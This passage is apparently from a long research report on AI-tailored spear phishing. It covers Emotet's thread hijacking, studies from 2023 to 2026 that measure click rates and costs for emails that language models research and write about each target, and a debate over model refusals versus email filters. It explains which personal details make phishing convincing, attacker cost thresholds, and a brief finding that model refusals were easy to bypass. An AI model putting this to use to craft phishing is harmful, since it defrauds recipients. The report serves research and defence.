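| Ordinary email account | $5 | $0.10 | −$14.55 |
| Small shop's account | $150 | $3 | −$1.50 |
| Clerk who can approve payments | $10,000 | $200 | $885 |

The tailored attack covers its cost once the gain from a success passes about $167 ($15 divided by 0.09). But the hour's work raises the success rate by only 7 percentage points over the generic message, so attackers do better sending the generic message to anyone worth less than about $214. If software did the same work for 15 cents, that threshold would fall to about $2, which is less than the ordinary account is worth. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured what automated tailoring costs.

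The argument applies to people who want money and have many possible victims. A spy, or somebody obsessed with a former partner, may value one target enough to spend months on that person. Arnaud du Tilh had good reason to prepare because he wanted to take over another man's whole life.

### Emotet and the copied conversation

Before language models arrived, Emotet's operators found a way to avoid the labour of forging familiarity by hand. Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing banking details and grew into a network of infected computers that its operators used to install other criminals' software. It spread by email, stealing the correspondence on each infected computer and using it to infect the victim's contacts.

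Cisco Talos (2019), a security research group, describes a case involving two aides to the mayor of a US city. Lisa had emailed Erin about advertisements for a ceremony, and Erin wrote back with questions. Emotet then infected Lisa's computer and stole her inbox. Erin soon received a reply in Lisa's name that quoted their real conversation and had an infected Word document attached. She was waiting for an answer, which could reasonably have come in a document.

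This technique, called thread hijacking, needed no human writer because the programs only had to copy a conversation and send it back to someone who had taken part in it. According to *Measures to protect against Emotet and dangerous e-mails in general*, a guide from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), the criminals had adapted and automated the methods of highly professional targeted attacks.

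Emotet could also forge replies quickly. *Case Study* (2020), by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, traces one infection on 3 September 2020. The last genuine email arrived at 15:35. Emotet infected the computer at 16:31 and sent the stolen email to its operators' servers three minutes later. The forged reply reached that email's sender at 18:22, 1 hour and 51 minutes after the infection. The conversation was less than three hours old, which made the reply more believable. Unit 42 says that Emotet tended to reuse the most recent messages because they were the most likely to fool someone.

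The method spread through real relationships, so people who had written to a victim more often were more likely to be attacked. Schultz, also of Cisco Talos, reports that Emotet's mail to US government and military addresses rose rapidly in December 2019, apparently because it had infected at least one person who worked for or with the government. A victim in one organisation could thus lead the criminals into another that they had not chosen as a target.

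Most of Emotet's email was ordinary spam at first. In April 2019, only about 8.5% of its messages contained a stolen conversation, a technique Cisco Talos calls "fairly expensive" compared with writing a new bulk message. After a break that summer, the share rose to almost a quarter. In June 2020, the operators also began adding stolen attachments to their emails, according to TechRadar's *This notorious malware steals your email attachments to attack your friends*.

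The forgeries had flaws that a careful reader could catch. Emotet usually sent them through other people's stolen accounts, so a familiar name might appear beside an unfamiliar address. Some of its attempts to impersonate an organisation were crude. It named one sender "Us.af" by cutting the end off the US Air Force's domain name. But a recipient who looked only at the conversation would have found nothing wrong.

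Police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Emotet was back by November. That month, the BSI (2021) warned organisations that familiar subject lines and quotations from real earlier emails made Emotet's messages look authentic and increased its success rate.

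## The first language-model phishing tests, 2023 to 2024

Emotet's operators automated the copying of real conversations, but a person still had to write any new message. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write these messages, in November 2022. Within months, researchers were testing how much it lowered the cost of tailored phishing and how many people fell for the messages. The models they used are now several generations old, so the click rates aren't reliable estimates for current models.

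### Letters to 600 members of Parliament

The earliest of these tests, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023), examined cost. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a separate email to each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. A simple program collected the members' Wikipedia pages, GPT-3.5 turned each page into a short biography, and the models used the biographies to write the emails. In the examples Hazell prints, the sender is an invented constituent who wants the member to read an attached report. GPT-3, an older model, produced a letter that could have gone to any member, while GPT-4's mentioned one member's earlier career and trade-union family.

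An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in security and needed only a few hours for the whole job, including background research. If that means three hours at the average US hourly wage of early 2024 ($34.55), the labour cost about 17 cents per email. Spread over 60,000 emails, the same three hours would cost less than a fifth of a cent per email. The work hardly grows with the number of targets, so an attack that was non-scalable in Herley's terms had become nearly scalable.

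Hazell never sent the emails, so the test has no click rate. He measured only the cost, c, in the condition p × G > c. Members of Parliament are also unusually easy to research, since each has a Wikipedia page, and they hear from unknown constituents as part of the job. The emails showed that the sender had read about the recipient, but did not forge a shared past. Any stranger could have read the same details, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

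### Four versions of a gift-card offer

For *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested whether people would click on phishing emails. They recruited 112 volunteers through campus flyers and university mailing lists, promising each a $5 gift card. They asked the volunteers about hobbies, shops and newsletters, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each volunteer then received one of four versions of an email offering a Starbucks gift card.

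One group got an existing phishing email, and another got one that GPT-4 had written from a short request. A third group got an email that the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible, fit the recipient's life and follow the conventions of such messages. The last group got an email that GPT-4 wrote while the researchers guided it with the same rules.

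The click rates were 19–28% for the existing phishing email, 30–44% for GPT-4 alone, 69–79% for the hand-made email and 43–81% for the combination. The lower figure in each range is a percentage of everyone in the group. Because only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up survey, the higher figure is a percentage of "active" people only, meaning those who clicked or answered the survey. It overstates the click rate because it leaves out people who read the email, distrusted it and ignored the survey.

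GPT-4 alone did worse than the experts, but the emails differed in more than their writing. The hand-made email had a logo and gave the recipient's name and university. GPT-4's version did not mention the university, which the researchers fixed in the combined version by making a more specific request. The offer also suited the audience, who were all already waiting for a gift card, and anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later. Under these conditions, even the off-the-shelf scam did well.

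### GPT-4 against a professional writer

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of a large public university for *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024). The team already sent staff test phishing emails every month, so the study did not have to rely on volunteers. The 9,129 recipients included more than 3,000 people in student jobs. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers edited the professional's drafts slightly so that the sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation matched those of GPT-4's emails.

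All the emails imitated lateral phishing, appearing to come from inside the university, and bypassed its mail filters. One appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor and concerned professional development. Another came from an official events address and offered eyewear for a coming solar eclipse. The third was a job offer from an employee the recipient did not know. Each version went to about 1,500 people, and the percentages below are shares of those recipients.

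| Apparent sender | Clicked, professional's email | Clicked, GPT-4's email | Entered data, professional's | Entered data, GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Events office | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown employee | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The two writers' click rates differed by more than chance would explain only for the eclipse email, where GPT-4's version got more clicks. Because each writer supplied only one email per scenario, even a test with 1,500 recipients can show which email worked better, but not which writer would usually do better.

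The apparent sender mattered far more than whether GPT-4 or a professional wrote the email. With either writer, the email that appeared to come from a supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, though the topics differed too. The supervisor relationship came from the university's public directory, which shows who reports to whom, and the genuine-looking internal address made the email convincing. GPT-4's contribution was to save the time a professional would have spent writing.

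Bethany and colleagues then sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents agreed most strongly that the internal address had led them to trust the email (4.77) and least strongly that its urgency had guided them (3.43). Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day. The researchers could not have known this, but in a large enough workplace a plausible guess about timing will be right for somebody.

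### The 101-person study

The most quoted figure of the period comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), in which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated the research on each target as well as the writing. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, followed in 2026. They recruited 101 volunteers much as before, using campus flyers, university mailing lists and a $5 gift card or charity donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field, and again expected targeted marketing emails.

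OpenAI's GPT-4o researched each volunteer by searching the web repeatedly, usually stopping after two to five sources, such as a personal website or a social media page. It then wrote a profile of the person's interests, recent projects and colleagues. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% covered the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described someone else. A criminal might do worse, because the volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field, which helped the tool distinguish them from others with the same name.

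The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. A control group got a generic message adapted from real spam. A second group all got the same email, written by human experts, offering places on a research project. For the other two groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each person an email based on their profile. In one of these groups, the researchers checked the profiles and emails and could correct them. They changed 48% of the emails, mostly by one or a few words.

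Heiding and colleagues report the click rates but not the number of clicks. The counts below come from the only set of whole-number group sizes that fits those rates and adds up to 101 people. The preprint's text gives the two Claude groups as 25 and 26 people, but the published percentages match only if those sizes are swapped.

| Email | Clicks / people | Click rate | Approximate 95% interval |
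|---|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 3 / 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 / 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Claude, fully automated | 14 / 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Claude with human checks | 14 / 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The last column uses the Wilson method, which gives the range of true rates that fit the observed clicks reasonably well. If p is the observed rate and n the number of people, the limits are

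(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the automated emails p is 14/26 and n is 26, which gives 35% and 71%. The emails clearly beat the control message, by somewhere between 17 and 61 percentage points. The claim that they performed on par with human experts is much weaker, since the same data would fit a model 26 points worse than the experts or 25 points better.

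The comparisons have other weaknesses. The control email, printed in full in the preprint, asked for $320 and advertised a workshop starting on 1 February 2024, although the other groups' emails had deadlines in November 2024. A more sensible generic email might have had a click rate well above 12%. The experts' 54% is also questionable, because the link in 11 of their 24 emails mistakenly extended over the rest of the message, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who got the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%.

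The study also cannot show how much the personal details helped. About 40% of the survey answers in the two Claude groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, against about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. But the experts wrote one text for everybody, knowing only that the recipients were students and researchers, and it drew as many clicks as Claude's individual ones. A research opportunity may have been familiar enough to this audience to attract clicks without personal details.

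### Volunteers, and the travels of 54%

A click rate from volunteers measures only how often people click after they have signed up for emails, described their work to the sender and been told that the messages will be targeted. The study itself created much of what the Phish Scale calls premise alignment, because the volunteers had agreed to receive emails about their field. People who answer flyers for a $5 reward may also be more likely than average to follow up on an offer.

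Other factors lowered the click rate. Only 60 of the 101 participants claimed the reward within a week or clicked, and Heiding and colleagues reasonably suggest that some of the rest never saw the email. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, which was on an unfamiliar domain, and an attacker using a taken-over account would have avoided that problem. On balance, the rate is still probably higher than it would be in ordinary inboxes. Bethany's recipients, who had not volunteered, clicked 21% of the time when the email seemed to come from their own supervisor. A later field trial with about 7,700 people can measure the size of the effect much more reliably.

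Random assignment makes the comparison between groups more reliable than the 54% figure, but it doesn't remove all bias. People who expect tailored messages may respond especially well to them, which would widen the gap over the control group.

Later accounts left out most of this. The Philippine news site Inquirer.net reported the result under the headline *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones*, although the human experts had also scored 54%. Adaptive Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, compares 54% with 12% for "traditional templates" and credits the Harvard Business Review.

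In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) summarized the 112-person study as showing that 60% of participants fell for "AI-automated phishing". But GPT-4 working alone had succeeded with 30–44% of participants, and only the version that experts had steered had a range that included 60%. Sjouwerman (2024), in *Bruce Schneier*, a post on the blog of the security-training company KnowBe4, welcomed the article as "the best budget ammo" in years.

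### Does cheap writing change phishing?

Heiding, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and their co-authors think that it does, and their best argument is about money and doesn't depend on the 54% figure. Two of the researchers timed themselves doing by hand what the tool did, for four targets. Research took about 23 minutes per person and writing another 10, or about $19 of labour at the average US wage. The automated version cost about four cents. Suppose, as in the invented example used earlier for Herley's argument, that tailoring raises the success rate from 2% to 9%. Tailoring by hand then pays only against victims worth more than about $277, while automated tailoring pays against anyone worth more than 57 cents, which is nearly everybody.

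On this view, the economics Herley described no longer protect the people they once did. The strongest version of the claim, published in Lawfare, is that automation may cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99% at scale and so end the trade-off between quality and economy. Heiding and colleagues add that filters that recognise known scam texts fail when every recipient gets a different text. They also found the models' built-in refusals easy to bypass.

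The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from those same refusals in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They grant that language models can write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person, having tried it themselves. But such emails, they write, "are just regular emails". A note about an urgent deadline is harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and where its link leads, and the model has neither piece of information. If it screens requests anyway, it will help some criminals and refuse some honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which have improved for two decades and work whether a person or a program wrote the message. They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what attackers could do without it.

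Their case is even stronger given Ho and colleagues' finding that criminals inside real mailboxes mostly sent generic messages anyway. Writing does not seem to have held them back. Getting the account and turning a stolen password into money were harder, and a language model that writes emails helps with neither.

The two camps disagree less about models than their papers' titles suggest. Hazell, like Heiding and colleagues, also says that phishing and marketing look alike to a model and that blunt restrictions would hurt legitimate users. An apparently anonymous reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects mainly to the blanket rule and argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the systems around it. The camps still disagree about whether cheap, individual messages will overload the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

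The evidence on those defences is mixed. At Bethany's university, automatic systems caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934 that led to incidents, so they stopped about 95%. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails, including all of those that Claude had written for the study, and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the scanner useless at a university that delivered 30 million emails in 90 days. A scanner also has few signs of phishing to detect when the message comes from a colleague's real account and contains no link, only a request to pay an invoice into a new account.

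Rising attack counts don't show who or what wrote the messages. Hazell cites the security company Darktrace, which saw a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" between January and February 2023 and attributed it to ChatGPT. Phishing incidents at Bethany's university rose 15% from 2022 to 2023.

A better test would repeat Ho and colleagues' count on recent mail with the same methods. If the effort of writing was the obstacle, the share of account-takeover attacks that use tailored messages should have risen well above 7%, and those messages should now reach people with little money as well as finance departments. A share still near 7%, even though anyone can now use capable models, would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The researchers would also need a better way to detect carefully written messages sent to a single person.

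Experiments could also help if they sent tailored and generic messages through working filters to people who had not signed up, and counted passwords or payments instead of clicks. Heiding and colleagues did not measure what happens after the click. They estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, using conversion rates from online marketing, where the median is 2.35%, and assuming $136 per victim. At a 54% click rate and the median conversion rate, an email earns about $1.72 and costs about 9 cents, so the attacker recovers the estimated $16,120 cost of building the tool after roughly 9,900 targets. At a 5% click rate, about what GPT-4's job offer achieved at the university, it would take more than 200,000 targets. With 5% clicking and the lowest conversion rate they consider, 0.6%, the attacker would lose money on every email. They also leave out the time it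 takes to turn a click into cash, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high.

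## Large trials and the effect of each added detail, 2025 to 2026

The first tests of automatically tailored phishing were small, and their participants had signed up to receive email. Later, a trial at a German university reached thousands of staff who had not volunteered, and a survey of American workers added personal details one layer at a time. These two studies give a better idea of how much tailoring helps, although the best-known figure from the German trial needs recalculating.

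### A trial on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. The trial was part of the university's mandatory phishing training, so it included people who would not have volunteered for a study.

The researchers started with only email addresses. Web searches found public information about 4,010 of the employees, so the other 3,731 could get only generic emails. From the 4,010, the researchers randomly picked 100 to get emails tailored by hand and 600 controls to get the generic emails. The remaining 3,310 each got an email tailored to them by a language model.

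For those 3,310, small models condensed up to five web pages into a short profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented people and wrote the email. Most of the emails were about university matters, such as conferences, seminars and possible collaborations. A senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote the 100 hand-tailored emails using the same information and invented senders, taking five minutes to read and two to write for each. One of the generic emails asked staff to change a password and closely resembled messages from earlier training. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a survey about internal communication.

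The senders were strangers from outside the university, and anyone could have found the personal details. Those details had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the trial measured how much relevance persuades people who share no history with the sender.

A week before the first emails went out, all staff received training material and were told to delete anything suspicious without clicking, even if they guessed it was part of the exercise. The warning probably lowered every click rate. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

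The researchers also had the spam filter whitelist their server so that it would let their emails through. This may have made little difference, because the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they exposed it to the attack. They add that once somebody had noticed the recurring sender names, a filter could have used them to catch the campaign. That partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who want email defences to look beyond the wording of a message.

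The models were weak even for their time. They had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and ran on a single graphics card. The researchers chose them to protect the staff's data and to mimic an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small side trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. An attacker with a model from late 2026 would probably do better than the main trial did.

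### Recalculating the click rates

The published click rates are 10.0% for emails tailored by a model, 24.2% for emails tailored by hand, 3.7% for generic emails written by a model, and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person. But the 10.0% is a share of the messages sent, while the other three are shares of the messages delivered. The table gives both rates for each kind of email.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate, sent | Click rate, delivered |
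|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Click rates are better calculated per delivered message than per message sent, because a fifth of the model's generic emails never arrived and so could not be clicked. Per delivered message, the emails tailored by a model had a click rate 2.6 times that of the two generic emails combined (10.4% against 3.9%). Per message sent, the ratio was 3.0.

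Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring by a model "almost triples" the click rate, and elsewhere give a factor of 2.74. Both claims are still in the version that the USENIX Security Symposium published in August 2026. The 2.74 seems to include the hand-tailored emails, because all the tailored emails together drew 354 clicks from 3,276 delivered messages (10.8%), which is 2.74 times 3.9%. *AI Goes Phishing*, a notice from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Czybik works, gives a factor of 2.4. BIFOLD doesn't explain the calculation, but 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the hand-written generic email is 2.4.

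The comparison depends more on which people are included than on which base is used for the rates. Everyone who got a tailored email had public information online, whereas most people who got a generic one had none. The 600 controls are a fairer comparison because the researchers drew them at random from the same pool as the tailored group. Of the 547 generic emails that reached the controls, 32 (5.9%) drew a click. Among people without public information the rate was 3.6%, perhaps because more of their accounts were out of use.

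Compared with the 5.9% rate, tailoring by a model multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The control group had only 32 clicks, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5. The trial is good evidence that cheap tailoring works, but "almost triples" overstates its effect on a given person.

Even the 1.8 is not purely the effect of personal details, since the topics differed too. A conference invitation may interest an academic more than a request to change a password, even without personal details. A generic conference invitation sent to everyone would have separated the two effects. In the 101-person study, the experts' single email about a research project drew as many clicks as Claude's individual ones, so a generic invitation could well have had a click rate above 5.9%.

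### Why people with long profiles clicked less

Recipients with more public information did not click more often. Czybik and colleagues divided recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written about them. The table compares each group with its controls, combining the results for the two generic emails. Rates are shares of delivered messages.

| Profile | Clicked, tailored by a model | Clicked, generic |
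|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

People with long and short profiles fell for the generic emails equally often, so those with long profiles do not seem to have been more careful in general. But tailoring the emails more than doubled the click rate for people with short profiles and barely changed it for people with long ones.

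Czybik and colleagues attributed this to the model, which used the facts directly when given only a few about a person, but paraphrased and drifted off topic when given many. They compared the most common words in each profile with those in the resulting email. For long profiles, 70% of the emails had little or no overlap, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

That difference seems too small to halve the click rate. Another of their measures, the share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email, had a median of 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. Because the long profiles contained more words, their emails probably reused more of those words.

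Errors may explain more, because a long profile offers more chances for a mistake that the recipient would spot. The groups are based on how much the model wrote about each person, which is not quite the same as how much was public, and Czybik and colleagues saw profiles that mixed up people with similar names. The recipients may also have differed in a way that the generic emails could not reveal. People at a university who have a lot of public information about them are presumably often established researchers, who receive many dubious conference invitations and know which conferences in their field exist. Czybik and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on who the recipients were.

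The researcher who wrote emails by hand got more than twice the model's click rate from much the same material. This is based on one writer and 99 delivered emails, and the true rate could be between 17% and 34%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the model's 10.4%. So the pages contained enough information to write a better email, and the small models failed to use it.

### What a click costs

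The automated emails cost about three cents each, including web searches and graphics card rental. Of those sent, 10.0% drew a click, so each click cost about 30 cents. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, which would cost $4.03 at the average US wage used earlier for Hazell's test ($34.55 an hour), and 24.0% of those emails drew a click.

| Tailored by | Cost per email | Clicks per 100 sent | Cost per click |
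|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.03 | 10 | $0.30 |
| Person | $4.03 | 24 | $16.80 |

Each click on the person's emails therefore costs about 56 times as much as a click on the model's. The person would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the model's cost per click. The model was also faster, at 45 seconds per email. In an eight-hour day, one graphics card would have produced about 640 emails and 64 clicks, compared with 69 emails and 16 clicks for one person.

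The cost of each additional click is a better guide to which method an attacker should use than cost per click, because a generic email costs next to nothing and also gets clicks. About 5.3 of every 100 people in the control group clicked on a generic email. Tailoring by a model added about 4.6 clicks per 100 emails for $3, or 65 cents each. Tailoring by hand added another 14 clicks per 100 emails for $400 more, or about $29 each.

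On those numbers, an attacker still does better to have a person write the message, rather than a model, when the target's click is worth more than $29. Few clicks lead to a loss, however. At the 2.35% conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from online marketing, an extra click is worth $29 only if each victim yields about $1,200. It would therefore still make sense to spend an hour of a person's time on a clerk who can approve payments, and to use the model for everyone else. If labour costs $5 an hour, the threshold falls to about $4 a click.

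The three-cent figure excludes building the system and the time the researchers spent reading every email before it went out. They removed four emails with inappropriate content. A criminal could skip this review and accept that a few messages would be absurd.

### Adding workplace details one layer at a time

The German trial compared tailored emails with generic ones, so it could not show which details mattered. *Engineered Persuasion*, the survey quoted earlier, was better suited to that question. Its researchers recruited 180 employed adults in the United States and asked each for a name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Each level included all the information from the level below.

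| Level | Information added | Mean convincingness, 0–100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The participants knew that all the messages were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was, then chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The model did not return four of the requested messages, which left 1,436 ratings. The last column shows what participants said they would do, and nobody clicked on anything.

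Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in the share of people who would open the link. Adding a name and job title raised the share by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and adding responsibilities made no difference. The jump came at the fourth level, which added a coworker and a project, the two details closest to a shared history. The survey introduced both at once, so its results cannot show which one caused the increase.

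The overall percentages understate the effect on a single person. The odds of opening the link (the share who would open it divided by the share who would not) rose from 0.47 at level 1 to 0.75 at level 4, a factor of 1.6. The researchers' statistical model, which compares each participant's answers with one another, puts the factor at 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 3.4. The two figures differ because some people would open almost anything and others almost nothing, so added detail has little effect on their answers.

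Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the message also fell with added detail, from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. As a share of all answers, reporting fell from about 25% to 16%. Deleting a message protects only the person who deletes it, whereas a report can alert security staff. The drop could be larger or smaller in a real office, because the survey did not let people ignore a message, as many probably would.

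GPT-4o chose the apparent sender of each email. The researchers sorted the emails by sender afterwards and present the comparison as exploratory. Participants would open the link in 47.3% of the 300 emails in which a named person mentioned the participant's coworker, compared with 35.1% of those in which a named person did not and 31.0% of those from a department. None of the emails appeared to come from the coworker.

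All 300 of the messages that worked best were at level 4, so the comparison mixes the effect of the coworker's name with the effects of everything else at that level. The other level 4 messages help separate them. Level 4 had 358 messages, of which 154 would have led to a click. The 300 accounted for 142 of those, leaving 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is lower than the rate at level 1. So an email could use all of the level 4 information and still do badly if it seemed to come from the wrong sender. But 58 messages are few, and the model may have used departments as senders for the kinds of request that people distrust anyway. An experiment that assigned senders at random would show how much the sender matters.

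### When a detail backfires

Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* explained why their most convincing messages worked and their least convincing ones failed. Of the 329 comments about how well a message fitted their job, 109 were negative, usually because the message got something wrong or was vague. One participant objected to a request for lesson plans with "I don't do lesson plans". Another received an email that mentioned an events team they didn't have.

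The participants had supplied the facts, so most of these mistakes were probably things the model had added. GPT-4o was given a person's workplace and job, and filled in the rest with details of a typical office.

A wrong detail is stronger evidence of forgery than a missing one. Genuine colleagues often leave out a person's projects, so an omission barely changes the likelihood ratio. They rarely mention a department that does not exist, and errors of this kind are much more common in forgeries than in genuine mail.

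An attacker should therefore add a detail only if it is likely enough to be right. Let B be the click rate without the detail, H the rate when it is right, W the rate when it is wrong, and q the chance that it is right. Adding it pays when

q > (B − W) / (H − W)

In the survey, B is 36.3% (level 3) and H is 43.0% (level 4). If a wrong coworker or project put everybody off, W would be 0 and the attacker would need to be right more than 84% of the time. If 20% of people would still open the link, the attacker would need to be right about 71% of the time. The survey measured stated intentions, so these thresholds are rough. Automated research on public facts may still be accurate enough to meet them, since Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of their tool's profiles accurate. Guessing who works with whom on which project is harder, and that detail helped most.

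A master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni's *Artificial Scams* (2025), suggests that getting the recipient's name right is essential and that a relevant topic does the most to draw people in. Its system inferred each name from an email address and sometimes got it wrong. The thesis also reports many more clicks on personalised emails than on a generic one. That comparison is weak, because the students who got personalised emails had signed up for the research through cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, while the others' addresses came from the university's IT department. The finding about names is less affected, since it compares people within the personalised group. It also fits the survey, in which adding a correct name and job title helped only a little, if people expect a correct name and notice only when it is wrong.

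Of the 62 survey comments about the channel a message arrived through, 58 were negative. One person would look for a shared document in Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat program, and would not click on an emailed link. Another would have expected a phone call about such a matter. These habits are hard for a model to guess because they vary between offices and public pages rarely record them.

Unusual requests also counted against a message. Of 161 comments about what the message asked for, 123 were negative, most often because it asked for passwords, sensitive documents or account checks. "We are not sent emails to update the accounts ourselves", one participant wrote. This limits how much familiarity can help a fraudster, who eventually has to ask for something. The fraudster can get around this by hiding the request inside a routine one, such as an invoice.

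The tone was also sometimes wrong. One message was "way too white collar" for a participant's colleagues, and the survey's model had no samples of how those colleagues wrote.

### Strangers judging emails built from Instagram posts

Social media contain more recent and more intimate details than a staff page. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write almost 18,000 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, for less than a cent each. For ethical reasons, they asked 70 strangers to judge a sample rather than sending any of the emails to those 200 people.

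Half of the strangers saw three of the models' emails, and the other half saw three real phishing emails from the collection of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group. Everybody also saw two ordinary business emails from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. On a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious), the models' emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44.

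The gap is large, but it is weak evidence of whether the emails would have fooled the people they described. The models made up most of the 17 to 50 names and other specifics in the emails, and only one or two came from the person's own posts. The raters were strangers who could not check these details, so an invented acquaintance looked as personal to them as a real one. The recipient would notice the inventions, and comments in the workplace survey suggest that they would count against the email.

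The real phishing emails were also a weak comparison, because an email enters such a collection only when somebody has recognised it as phishing, so the most convincing ones may be missing. Another reason for caution is that the group that saw the models' phishing rated ordinary Enron emails 3.11, more suspicious than the phishing. The Enron emails were private business messages from about 25 years ago, and the raters did not know who the people in them were. Their ratings probably reflect how clear and polished a message was, and language models are good at writing clear, polished messages.

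In the same ratings, the model-written emails that seemed more personalised also tended to seem less suspicious, with a moderate correlation of −0.49 across the 35 emails. This gives some support to the idea that people read detail as a sign of honesty even when they cannot check it, though the same raters gave both scores.

### Older volunteers in California

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) focused on people who are especially exposed to fraud. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing almost $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The researchers recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club, and sent each person one to three emails written by commercial or open models. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails.

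Twelve of the 108 people (11%, with a plausible range of 6% to 18%) clicked on a link. The researchers describe these twelve as "compromised", but clicking took them to a page that explained the study, and nobody entered a password or sent money. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

The 11% is the share of people who clicked at least once, and each person had several chances. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the rate per message was about 4.5%. If every message had the same independent 4.5% chance of a click, someone who received two or three would click at least once about 11% of the time, and someone who received ten would do so 37% of the time. A rate per person is therefore hard to interpret without the number of messages each person received.

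The study had no group of younger people and no generic email for comparison, so it cannot show that older people are easier to fool or that the models' emails worked better than ordinary spam. The example the researchers print is a short message that would suit anyone in the group, with a blank for the name, so the test also provides no evidence about shared history. The 4.5% is close to the rate for generic emails sent to warned university staff in Braunschweig, but the two groups have little in common.

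### Why 54%, 43% and 10% are not comparable

The three best-known rates for tailored emails measure different things in different people, so the apparent sharp fall between 2024 and 2026 may not mean that attackers became less successful.

| Rate | People | What counted | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (Heiding and colleagues) | 26 volunteers | A click | Targeted marketing emails would come |
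| 43% (*Engineered Persuasion*) | 180 paid workers, 358 ratings | Saying they would open the link | Every message was simulated phishing |
| 10% (Czybik and colleagues) | 3,310 university staff | A click, per message sent | A phishing exercise would come |

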